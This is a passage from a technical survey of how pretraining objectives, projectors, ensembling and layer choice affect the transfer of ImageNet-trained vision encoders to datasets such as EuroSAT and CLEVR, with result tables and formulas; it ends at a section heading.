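The food, cars and pets columns in the table give linear-probe accuracy on frozen encoders. The last column is the average over eight datasets after fine-tuning. Class separation, defined below, ranges from 0 to 1.

| Objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
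| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Extra weight penalty | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
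| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Every alternative training objective except squared error beat the ordinary softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. But the ordinary softmax gave the best frozen features on six of the eight other datasets and tied for best on a seventh. Cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on car models. The ordinary softmax also did better on most datasets with a k-NN read-out, so the result doesn't depend on using a linear probe.

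Fine-tuning removed almost all of these differences. On car models, the squared-error network's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 91.4%, about the same as the softmax network's 91.3%. Averaged over the eight datasets, the best objective led the softmax by 0.2 points, which was not significant. Cosine softmax and logit normalisation ended about a point behind, mostly because of one scene dataset, SUN397.

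This is probably because the choice of loss mainly affects the last few blocks of the network. Kornblith and colleagues found that earlier layers were very similar whatever the objective, and that fine-tuning changes the late layers most. Fine-tuning can therefore repair the layers that the loss affects, which is impossible when the encoder is frozen.

None of the eight datasets contains satellite images or rendered scenes. The test furthest from ImageNet used chest X-rays, with linear classifiers predicting five conditions in 22,431 held-out images. Softmax features did best on four conditions and tied for best on the fifth. For an enlarged heart, the area under the ROC curve (50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 76.2 with softmax, 70.0 with cosine softmax and 64.9 with squared error. So the harm extends beyond ordinary photographs, though the X-ray test didn't measure the effect on counting.

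### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues explain the pattern by how tightly each objective packs the images of a class together. They measure this with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images, with every class counting equally.

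Suppose there are two classes, beagles and elevators, with two images each. The beagle vectors point 30° to either side of a central direction, and the elevator vectors point 30° to either side of a direction perpendicular to the first. The two beagles are 60° apart, so their distance is $1 - \cos 60° = 0.5$. The formula also pairs each image with itself, at distance 0, so $\bar d_{\text{within}} = 0.25$. The average distance between a beagle and an elevator is 1. That gives $\bar d_{\text{total}} = (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625$ and $R^2 = 1 - 0.25/0.625 = 0.6$.

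If each class tightens until its vectors lie only 5° from its centre, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ drops to 0.008, $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ drops to 0.504, and $R^2$ rises to about 0.985. This tighter clustering helps on the original task because a new beagle photograph can land well away from the other beagles and still be much closer to them than to the elevators.

Suppose, though, that one beagle picture shows a single dog and the other shows two, and a new task is to tell them apart. With vectors of length 1, the gap between the two pictures shrinks from 1.0 to 0.17. A linear probe then needs weights nearly six times as large to produce the same difference in score, which makes a penalty on squared weights about 33 times as large. The vectors still encode the difference, but small amounts of unrelated variation can now obscure it.

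The best evidence that separation matters comes from varying the temperature of cosine softmax while keeping the rest of the loss the same. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased class separation ($R^2$) from 0.236 to 0.562 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but reduced accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it further to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% and cut car accuracy to 25.7%. Beyond a certain point, tighter classes harm transfer without improving performance on the original task.

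Tightly clustered classes do help when the new labels match the old ones. Pets was the only dataset where several alternative losses beat softmax, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Cosine softmax also beat softmax, 24.8% to 21.8%, on sketches of ImageNet classes, which look very different from the training photographs but have the same labels. New labels may therefore be a bigger problem than new kinds of image, which would be a bad sign for counting and distance tasks, since their labels are not ImageNet classes.

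Class separation doesn't fully explain how well features transfer. The extra weight penalty separates classes more than logit normalisation does, yet its features transfer better to food and cars. ImageNet accuracy can also improve with little change in separation. Stronger data augmentation raised the softmax network's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while its class separation ($R^2$) rose only from 0.349 to 0.353.

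### Neural collapse

The extreme case of class separation is neural collapse, in which all training images of a class have nearly the same representation. The class averages also spread out as evenly as possible, with equal angles between every pair, and the final layer's weights line up with them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measure the first property with

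$$\mathcal{NC}1 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B^{+}\,\Sigma_W)}{C}.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class averages, and $C$ is the number of classes. Lower values mean more collapse, and 0 means each class has become a single point.

In a fully collapsed encoder, a photograph of one beagle and a photograph of two would have the same vector, so no probe could count the dogs. ImageNet networks are far from fully collapsed. Kornblith and colleagues found a value of 21.2 for the softmax, 9.0 for label smoothing and 2.7 for the logit penalty. The definition of collapse also covers only images from the training classes. A satellite patch or a rendered cylinder belongs to none of these classes, so even complete collapse on ImageNet wouldn't determine its representation.

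Harun and colleagues tried to prevent collapse in the encoder by adding a term to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the representation of image $n$, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over a training batch. If the representations of two images move very close together, the logarithm becomes strongly negative and the loss rises sharply. The experiment also used a frozen projector after the encoder, designed to collapse the classes there instead of in the encoder. It replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using the other images in the batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

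In one experiment, three small networks were pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes and probed on eight datasets: birds, aircraft, flowers, pets, two sets of everyday objects, artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and objects outside ImageNet's classes. None of the datasets contains satellite images or rendered 3D scenes.

| Network | Error on ImageNet-100, before → after | Average transfer error, before → after |
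|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 12.2 → 12.6% | 49.5 → 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.4 → 16.1% | 49.4 → 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 31.8 → 32.0% | 52.7 → 52.6% |

Performance on ImageNet-100 drops by less than a point in every case, but only VGG17 improves much in transfer. The new loss term doesn't explain all of that improvement, since a VGG17 with the full method but ordinary batch normalisation had a transfer error of 52.0%, worse than the unmodified network.

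Another of their comparisons suggests that collapse doesn't fully explain transfer error. Training the VGG17 encoder with squared error instead of cross-entropy left it about equally collapsed (an $\mathcal{NC}1$ of 2.27 versus 2.18), but its transfer error was 59.6% rather than 41.9%.

More recent work has even improved transfer by encouraging collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) introduce two losses that scale every representation and every class's weight vector to length 1, as cosine softmax does. One loss compares each class vector with all the images in the batch, instead of each image with all the class vectors. The other changes the normalisation so that pulling an image towards its own class doesn't interfere with pushing it away from the others. Both losses come close to full collapse and beat cross-entropy on ImageNet. The paper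 also reports an average relative improvement of 5.5% in transfer, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 63.3%.

This is hard to reconcile with the poor transfer of cosine softmax. The average is good evidence that collapse doesn't always harm transfer, but it doesn't separate nearby tasks from distant ones, so it doesn't show the effect on land cover or counting.

### Supervised training with a projector

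In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) added a projector to supervised training on ImageNet, placing it between the encoder and the loss. Because the projector is closer to the loss than the encoder's output is, its layers can specialise in ImageNet's classes. It has one to three hidden layers of 2,048 units, followed by a layer of 256 units. They also trained on one large crop and eight small crops of each image.

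The transfer score in the table is the average log odds over 13 datasets, with all encoders frozen. A score of 0.25 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%, and 1.33 to about 79%.

| Training, all with small crops | ImageNet | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, no projector | 78.9% | 1.23 |
| Cosine softmax, no projector | 79.7% | 0.25 |
| Cosine softmax, 1 hidden layer | 79.8% | 1.15 |
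| Cosine softmax, 2 hidden layers | 78.6% | 1.31 |
| Cosine softmax, 3 hidden layers | 77.5% | 1.33 |

The increase from 0.25 to 1.15 mostly reverses the drop caused by cosine softmax. Three hidden layers improve the score by only 0.10 over the ordinary softmax, equivalent to going from about 77% to 79%, and lower ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. Two layers give most of that gain while lowering ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

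The 13 datasets include EuroSAT, which gives direct evidence on satellite images. The next table compares the two final models, t-ReX (three hidden layers) and t-ReX* (one), with DINO and the heavily tuned supervised network RSB-A1. All four are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet | EuroSAT | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSB-A1 | 79.8% | 95.7% | 54.0% | 93.1% |
| t-ReX* | 80.2% | 96.2% | 64.7% | 93.0% |
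| t-ReX | 78.0% | 97.5% | 74.2% | 92.6% |
| DINO | 74.8% | 97.7% | 67.4% | 88.9% |

On EuroSAT, t-ReX makes 42% fewer errors than RSB-A1 and nearly matches DINO, which used no labels. With 2,048 output values, it also scores higher than the 95.92% that Bordes and colleagues got with 32,768, although the probes differ. The four networks also differ in augmentation and length of training, so the objective may not account for the whole gap. But all four learned from ImageNet, and the choice of training method alone cut EuroSAT errors by up to about half. None of the 13 datasets contained rendered scenes.

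Sariyildiz and colleagues looked for the cause in the representations. Adding a projector spread out the images within each ImageNet class, as the class-separation account predicts. But adding small crops pulled them closer together and also improved transfer. On the downstream datasets, the spread within classes was not strongly related to accuracy.

Projectors also made the representation much less sparse, and less sparse features transferred better. Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with 92.8% of the softmax network's output values non-zero, compared with under 25% for cosine softmax and squared error. But sparsity can't be harmful in itself, since the widest encoders of Bordes and colleagues were very sparse and transferred well.

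### Combining labels with self-supervision

A network can also learn from both labels and a self-supervised task. Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) do this in two stages in *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*. They start with a self-supervised encoder, add a classifier, and train both on ImageNet's labels, but they update the encoder only once for every $T$ updates of the classifier. With $T = 1$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and as $T$ grows it approaches a linear probe. When $T$ is large, training fits the labels mainly by changing the classifier, so the encoder changes slowly.

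When training started from SwAV, a self-supervised method based on clustering, transfer was best at $T = 3$. More frequent updates made the encoder's features less diverse. Nayman and colleagues measure diversity from the weights alone, by clustering similar weight vectors in each layer and dividing the number of clusters by the number of vectors. MoCo-v2 started with less diverse features and did best with the most frequent updates.

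Across 40 models, diversity multiplied by ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with linear-probe transfer and 0.93 with fine-tuned transfer. This suggests that both matter, though many of the models are variants of the same few encoders and so aren't independent tests. The method raises ImageNet accuracy above that of the self-supervised model it starts from. The 15 downstream datasets cover objects, animals, food, vehicles, textures and scenes, all in ordinary photographs, so the method's effect on satellite images and rendered scenes is unknown.

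For rendered scenes, VTAB is still the best evidence on combined objectives. Adding rotation prediction to training on labels improved the average score on its structured tasks. But Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned those encoders, and a frozen encoder might not show the same benefit.

### Joining separately trained networks

Joining the outputs of several networks leaves the objective alone and relies on chance differences between training runs. Zhang and Bottou explain why this can help with new tasks even if it adds little on the old one. Let $C_P(\Phi)$ be the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach on data $P$ using the features $\Phi$. If two training runs both find the best possible features for $P$, then

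$$C_P(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) = C_P(\Phi_1) = C_P(\Phi_2).$$

The joined features have the same loss as either half alone, because each half is already optimal and the classifier can ignore the other. On different data $Q$, these losses need not be equal, and $\Phi_1$ may contain useful information that $\Phi_2$ lacks.

Increasing the number of joined ResNet-50s from four to ten raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 78.36%, but raised accuracy on iNaturalist's species by 3.1 points, to 49.65%. Joining networks doesn't reduce ImageNet accuracy, but ten networks need ten times as much computation per image as one and produce 20,480 values.

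Separate training runs may not be necessary. In tests with one or five labelled examples per class, Zhang and Bottou joined five snapshots of a ResNet-18 taken during a single run. The combined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot, so the network had evidently learned useful features during training and then lost them.

Fine-tuning can undo the benefit. Zhang and Bottou got poor results when they joined several networks and fine-tuned them together. They got much better results when they fine-tuned each network separately, froze them all, and then fitted a classifier to the joined outputs.

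They also tested tumour detection in tissue slides from a hospital whose images the networks hadn't seen. Joining 20 networks raised accuracy from 66.6% to 76.5%. Training one network to reproduce the outputs of all 20 gave 73.2%, keeping much of the gain while using a fraction of the compute to run. However, the networks had trained on slides from other hospitals with the same labels, so the task wasn't new to them.

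The experiments that transferred from ImageNet used only iNaturalist and the two CIFAR datasets, with no satellite images or rendered scenes. Joining networks may also not help much with CLEVR counting, because it helps only if some of the networks happen to keep the missing feature. If the objective pushes every network to ignore the number of objects, joining ten of them won't recover that information.

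## Probing the network layer by layer

A feature that is missing from an encoder's output may still be present earlier in the network. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found that the training loss mainly affects the last few blocks, which is one reason to look at earlier layers. The usual method is to freeze the network, fit a separate linear probe to each layer's output, and compare the accuracies. If accuracy on the original task peaks at the last layer but accuracy on a new task peaks several layers earlier, the layers in between improved accuracy on the original task and reduced it on the new one. The gap $G_{\text{layer}}$ is the drop in new-task accuracy from the best layer for that task to the encoder's output.

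Each block receives only the previous block's output, so a later block can't contain information about the image that an earlier one lacks. Probe accuracy can still rise with depth, because later blocks may rearrange the information so that a linear boundary can separate the classes. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that later blocks have discarded information, since they may only have made the classes harder to separate with a linear boundary.

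### Best layers for ImageNet, EuroSAT and CLEVR

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a projector on top, then probed them. The title is their name for cutting off a network's last layers after training, as self-supervised researchers do when they discard the projector. Their projectors had three layers of 2,048 units, the same length as the encoder's output, so the probes on the encoder's output and the three projector layers were all the same size.

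On ImageNet itself, removing the projector improved self-supervised networks by up to 30 points but made a supervised network worse. The best layer was different for other tasks.

| Pretraining | Probe's task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | last projector layer |
| Labels | CLEVR, Places205 | second projector layer |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, all labels | encoder output |
| SimCLR | EuroSAT, CLEVR, ImageNet with 1% of labels | first projector layer |

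Probe performance on EuroSAT and CLEVR peaks at an earlier layer than on ImageNet in the supervised network, as expected, but one layer later than on ImageNet in SimCLR. Distant tasks therefore don't always need earlier layers.

In both networks, the best layer for CLEVR came after the encoder's usual output. The projector can't have added information about the scene, so it must have made the existing information easier to extract with a linear probe. A linear probe on the first projector layer is in effect a nonlinear probe on the encoder, with a hidden layer that ImageNet pretraining has already fitted. Some of the low CLEVR scores at the encoder's output may therefore be low because the information is hard to extract linearly, not because it has been lost.

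The best layer also depends on the architecture and on whether the model overfitted during training. When Bordes and colleagues trained a vision transformer with SimCLR, even ImageNet accuracy peaked at the first projector layer. A supervised ResNet-50 that overfitted its training images had similar ImageNet accuracy at every layer they probed, while the accuracy of a well-regularised one varied widely between layers.

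In another experiment, they trained a supervised network on 250 ImageNet classes and probed it on the remaining 750, in groups of 250. Performance on the original classes peaked in the projector. Performance on the new classes peaked earlier, although the paper gives the best layer as the encoder's output in one place and the first projector layer in another. Corrupting the images while keeping the labels had less effect than changing the classes. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, the error measure (lower is better) was 63.3 at the encoder's output, 58.0 at the first projector layer and 59.0 at the last.

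### Rendered objects and pairs chosen by class

Bordes and colleagues compared two training tasks on the same images, which they rendered from 3D models of everyday objects standing on a coloured floor under a lamp. They varied the object's rotation, the floor's colour, and the lamp's colour and position. They trained one network to predict rotation and another with SimCLR, then fitted linear regressions at each layer to predict every factor.

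In the network trained on rotation, the last layer predicted rotation best, while other factors, such as the lamp's angle, were easiest to predict three to five layers before the output. In the SimCLR network, all the factors were easiest to predict before the projector, with rotation best at the fourth block and the lamp's colour at the third. This order is consistent with SimCLR's use of colour jitter, which trains a network to ignore colour. The earlier layers had fewer values, so their better results can't be due to larger probes. The experiment shows that a training task can make other properties of the same images harder to predict from later layers. It doesn't measure transfer from photographs, because neither network was trained on ImageNet.

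In another experiment, Bordes and colleagues kept SimCLR's loss but changed which images it pulls together. SimCLR normally pairs two altered views of one image. They also tried pairing each image with its nearest neighbour, found using an already trained self-supervised network, and pairing images from the same ImageNet class. With class pairs, ImageNet accuracy was much higher at the projector's output than at the encoder's, the reverse of the usual result. With nearest-neighbour pairs, removing the projector helped less on several tasks.

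This is the best evidence in the paper that a mismatch between tasks, rather than a general defect of self-supervised losses, makes the last layers transfer badly. It also suggests that better-chosen pairs could help with CLEVR. For counting, a useful pair would be two scenes with the same number of objects, but choosing such pairs requires the labels that self-supervised training is meant to avoid.

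### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) proposes that large supervised networks split into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, build features that a linear classifier can separate. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress those features, add little accuracy on the training task and harm transfer to other data.

The start of the tunnel is defined as the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% in a stricter version. For VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, this is layer 7 at both thresholds. For ResNet-34 trained on the same dataset, it is layer 20 of 34 at the 95% threshold.

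One measure of compression is the number of directions in which a layer's outputs vary appreciably, counted as the singular values of their covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19's tunnel this number falls to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10, so the tunnel looks like neural collapse spread over many layers.

When Masarczyk and colleagues probed the same networks on ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and declined through it. Among the other datasets they tried, accuracy fell least on STL-10. Its photographs come from a different source, but nine of its ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10. This matches the finding on sketches of ImageNet classes, where tight clustering did no harm as long as the labels stayed the same.

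Adding layers to a simple fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. Training on fewer classes also lengthened the tunnel, whereas the number of training images had little effect on its length in VGG-19. If ImageNet encoders behaved this way, the last layer would be the wrong one to take features from for almost any new task. But all these networks were trained on 32×32-pixel images with at most 100 classes.

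### A larger test of the tunnel effect

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun and colleagues checked whether the effect holds under more realistic conditions. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or subsets of ImageNet with up to 100 classes, fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers, and tested each network on eight new datasets.

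Their main measure is the percentage of performance retained. If $a_m$ is the accuracy at the best layer for a new dataset and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the layer just before the network's own classifier, then

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

For example, a supervised ResNet-50 scored 17.22% on aircraft models at that final layer and about 46.17% at its best layer. The final layer therefore retains $r = 100 \times 17.22/46.17 \approx 37.3\%$ of the best accuracy, and the gap $G_{\text{layer}}$ is about 29 points.

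The table shows average values of $r$ under different training conditions. The comparison of class counts uses 10,000 training images throughout.

| Training condition | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| 10 classes | 29.61% |
| 50 classes | 68.72% |
| 100 classes | 79.57% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 68.63% |
| Images of 64 × 64 pixels | 69.78% |
| Images of 128 × 128 pixels | 77.25% |
| Images of 224 × 224 pixels | 78.37% |
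| No augmentation | 64.26% |
| Random crops and flips | 78.41% |

The number of classes had the largest effect on retention. With 100 classes, increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 barely changed retention, from 79.6% to 77.2%. More varied labels therefore seem to help more than extra examples of the same labels. Retention fell with depth, from 89.2% in an 11-layer VGG network to 69.4% in a 17-layer version.

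A network can have a high $r$ even if its features are poor. A small vision transformer trained on 32-pixel images without augmentation retained 95.3%, but its average accuracy on the new datasets was only 32.3%. A ResNet-18 trained on 224-pixel images without augmentation retained less, 80.8%, but had a higher average accuracy of 40.3%. None of the transformer's layers transferred well, so there was little accuracy to lose.

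Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80%, and four retained at least 95%. Harun and colleagues conclude that the tunnel isn't universal and disappears if the training data are diverse enough.

### ResNet-50 as the exception

Harun and colleagues then tested eight public networks trained on the full ImageNet-1k. Four vision transformers and two ConvNeXts retained between 95.4% and 99.7% on average, which means practically no tunnel. The other two were ResNet-50s. The supervised one retained 82.0%, and the one trained with SwAV retained 86.2%. Harun and colleagues call the effect in these two weak, although by their own cut-offs 80% to 90% counts as medium.

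Most of the evidence on pretraining bias comes from ResNet-50, which VTAB, the width experiments and the comparison of nine losses all used heavily. Part of the bias in those studies may therefore come from the architecture rather than from ImageNet. The damage also varies greatly by task. The supervised ResNet-50 retained 99.8% on STL-10 but only 37.3% on aircraft.

The exact size of the ResNet-50 effect is open to doubt. The supervised version was trained with heavy augmentation, and earlier comparisons showed that the training recipe alone can greatly change how well frozen features transfer. The probes may also have stopped too early. With 6,667 training images of aircraft, batches of 512 and 30 passes, each probe took only about 400 steps. At the learning rate used for the supervised ResNet-50, a weight can move by only roughly 0.2 in that time, which favours layers whose values happen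 to be large.

The choice of test data is a more important limitation. Seven of the eight new datasets contain ordinary photographs of birds, flowers, pets, aircraft and other objects, and the eighth contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. None has satellite images or rendered scenes, and every label names an object. A vision transformer that retains 96% on these tasks could still lose most of the distance information it computed, and the experiments on reading out intermediate layers suggest that this happens.

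### Reading from several layers

If useful features exist before the output, a practitioner can simply read them there. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, do this with features from every layer at once. They justify it with an approximation to fine-tuning. Let $F(x; w)$ be one of the network's outputs for image $x$, and suppose that fine-tuning changes the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ by a small amount $\Delta w_{ij}$. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, then

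$$F(x; w^*) \approx F(x; w) + \sum_i h_i\, c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta w_{ij}.$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the fine-tuned weights. A small amount of fine-tuning therefore has about the same effect as adding a weighted sum of the activations from all layers. A linear probe on those activations can compute such a sum without changing the encoder. But the coefficients $c_i(x)$ depend on the image, while a probe uses the same weights for every image, so the approximation is good only if the coefficients don't vary much across images.

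A ResNet-50 can produce 1.7 million such activations, far too many for a probe with 1,000 labelled images. Evci and colleagues reduce the number in stages. They average each layer's feature maps over patches of the image and scale each layer's features to the same overall length. They then train a linear classifier on everything, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. The score of feature $i$ is

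$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is its weight for class $j$. They keep the features with the highest scores, often a few thousand, and train a new classifier on those alone. Cross-validation on the training images decides how many to keep.

The table shows results on VTAB with 1,000 labels per task. Both encoders were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and "linear probe" means a probe on the usual output.

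| Encoder and method | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | CLEVR counting | CLEVR distance | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, linear probe | 92.4% | 73.3% | 39.7% | 39.9% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-50, Head2Toe | 94.3% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 59.5% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 73.3% | 54.6% | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| ViT-B, linear probe | 90.8% | 67.2% | 38.5% | 36.2% | 52.8% |
| ViT-B, Head2Toe | 95.0% | 79.9% | 49.3% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
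| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 95.0% | 76.0% | 71.5% | 60.5% | 63.2% |

For ResNet-50, Head2Toe raises average accuracy by about 16 points on structured tasks but only one point on specialised tasks. The gain on natural tasks is about five points, almost all of it from reading house numbers. On EuroSAT, accuracy rises by 1.9 points, which removes a quarter of the errors. On CLEVR distance, the frozen encoder goes from 15 points below a network trained from scratch (54.8%) to nearly 5 points above it. An ImageNet network evidently computes some information about depth, even though a linear probe on its output recovers little of it.

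Head2Toe also compares well with widening the network. With only 1,000 labels, its counting score matches that of the widest ResNet-50 in the width experiments, and its distance score is 5 points higher. It also doesn't require pretraining a new encoder. The two studies trained their probes differently, so the exact margins mean little.

The vision transformer gains 22 points on CLEVR distance, although a similar ViT-B retained 96% of its performance in the tests by Harun and colleagues. The absence of a tunnel on photographs of objects is therefore weak evidence that there is none on rendered scenes.

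Depth in the network may not be the only reason for these gains. A standard probe averages features over the whole image, while Head2Toe's patch averages preserve rough positions, which could help with distance whichever layer they come from. Harun and colleagues avoided this difference by using the same two-by-two grid at every layer of their convolutional networks. Evci and colleagues show that having more features doesn't fully explain the gains either. When they added the single best extra layer to ResNet-50's output, choosing it on the test data, average accuracy rose by 3.5 points. Adding the output of a second ResNet-50 instead, for the same total number of features, came within a point of that. Joining two networks therefore gives most of this smaller gain, but it takes twice the computation.

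The paper also reports that intermediate layers help most on tasks far from ImageNet, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between closeness to ImageNet and benefit. Closeness is linear-probe accuracy minus the accuracy of training from scratch, and benefit is the improvement over the linear probe. A poor linear probe lowers closeness and raises benefit, so some negative correlation would appear even if distance from ImageNet had no effect. The results for individual tasks are better evidence.

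### The cost of choosing layers

No single choice of layers works for every task. When Evci and colleagues used features selected for one VTAB task on another, accuracy usually fell. A user therefore needs labels from the new task both to select features and to train the classifier. Evci and colleagues also found that selecting individual features worked better than selecting whole layers.

With few labels, that choice is noisy. With 200 validation images, as in VTAB, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, as large as the EuroSAT gain. Comparing layers on the same images and using cross-validation both reduce the noise, but a small benefit could still go undetected. A gain of 20 points on CLEVR distance is easy to detect. For EuroSAT, using every layer with an ordinary weight penalty may be enough, since this approach scored 95.0% with ResNet-50, slightly better than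 Head2Toe's selection.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. One pass through the encoder produces the activations of all its layers, and they never change, so a user can store them. Head2Toe needed about 0.5% of the training computation of fine-tuning for ResNet-50 and about 1% of the storage per task. Because Head2Toe needs so little computation, Evci and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for it and only four for fine-tuning. This unequal search makes Head2Toe's lead over fine-tuning on ResNet-50 less convincing, especially for counting, where a longer search had nearly doubled the accuracy of Zhai and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50. The fine-tuned vision transformer was already 22 points ahead of Head2Toe on counting, which suggests that some of the information needed for counting can't be read linearly from any layer of the frozen network.

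### Large encoders and alignment tuning

Recent encoders trained on billions of images also lose useful features in their last layers. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model with 1.9 billion parameters on 5.4 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on captioned videos. They compared its layers with those of large AIMv2 and DINOv2 models on classification, visual question answering, object detection, depth estimation and tracking. The best layer varied by task in all three models. The Perception Encoder's middle layers roughly matched DINOv2 on spatial tasks, but its last layer did much worse on most of these tasks.

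The Perception Encoder was trained on far more varied images than ImageNet's, yet its late layers still specialise in matching pictures to captions. This counts against the idea that diverse data are enough to remove the tunnel. The spatial tests used trained decoders on grids of features, so they don't show how well a count or a distance could be estimated from a single vector.

Bolya and colleagues also traced how the pattern arose. Starting from ordinary CLIP training, they changed one part of the training at a time and measured object detection at each layer of a smaller model. Together the changes improved the best layer by almost 10 points of average precision, the standard detection score. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, raising the image resolution in stages. They estimate that the smaller model uses its final six layers to turn general features into the single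 vector that CLIP's loss requires. Better pretraining can therefore greatly improve an encoder's intermediate layers without improving its output.

Alignment tuning is further training that moves the useful features to the last layer, so the user no longer has to search for a layer. For spatial tasks, the encoder learns to produce output that matches its own frozen intermediate features and the way SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, relates different parts of an image. For language tasks, it is trained together with a language model. The tuning requires access to the weights and much more computation than a probe. It also produces separate encoders for language and spatial tasks, so the user still has to know which kind of information the task needs.

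## Tests of which visual cues ImageNet models use

Layer probes show what information a network holds, but its decisions may ignore much of it. One explanation of poor transfer is that training on ImageNet makes networks rely on the wrong visual cues. *Texture Bias Of CNNs Limits Few-Shot Classification Performance* (2019) considers the hypothesis that texture, such as fur, works well for new pictures of the training classes, while overall shape carries over better to new classes. For satellite images, the problem could instead be relying too much on shape, because a wheat field has a texture and a colour but no characteristic outline.

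### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on pictures in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. All four networks in the test had classified every source picture correctly.

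If $n_s$ answers name the shape and $n_t$ name the texture, the shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet networks strongly prefer texture.

A network can classify many ImageNet pictures from local texture alone. A modified ResNet-50 that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. The patch-limited network scored only 10.0% on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these images reached a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture doesn't force a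 preference for texture. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar preference to ImageNet-trained networks, so the preference isn't specific to ImageNet.

A stronger shape bias didn't improve transfer by itself. On Pascal VOC, an object-detection dataset, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 70.7 and the one trained only on stylised images scored 70.6. Training on both stylised and ordinary images gave 74.0, and further training on ordinary ImageNet raised this to 75.1. The gain therefore required the original photographs too.

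### Augmentation, objective and hidden shape information

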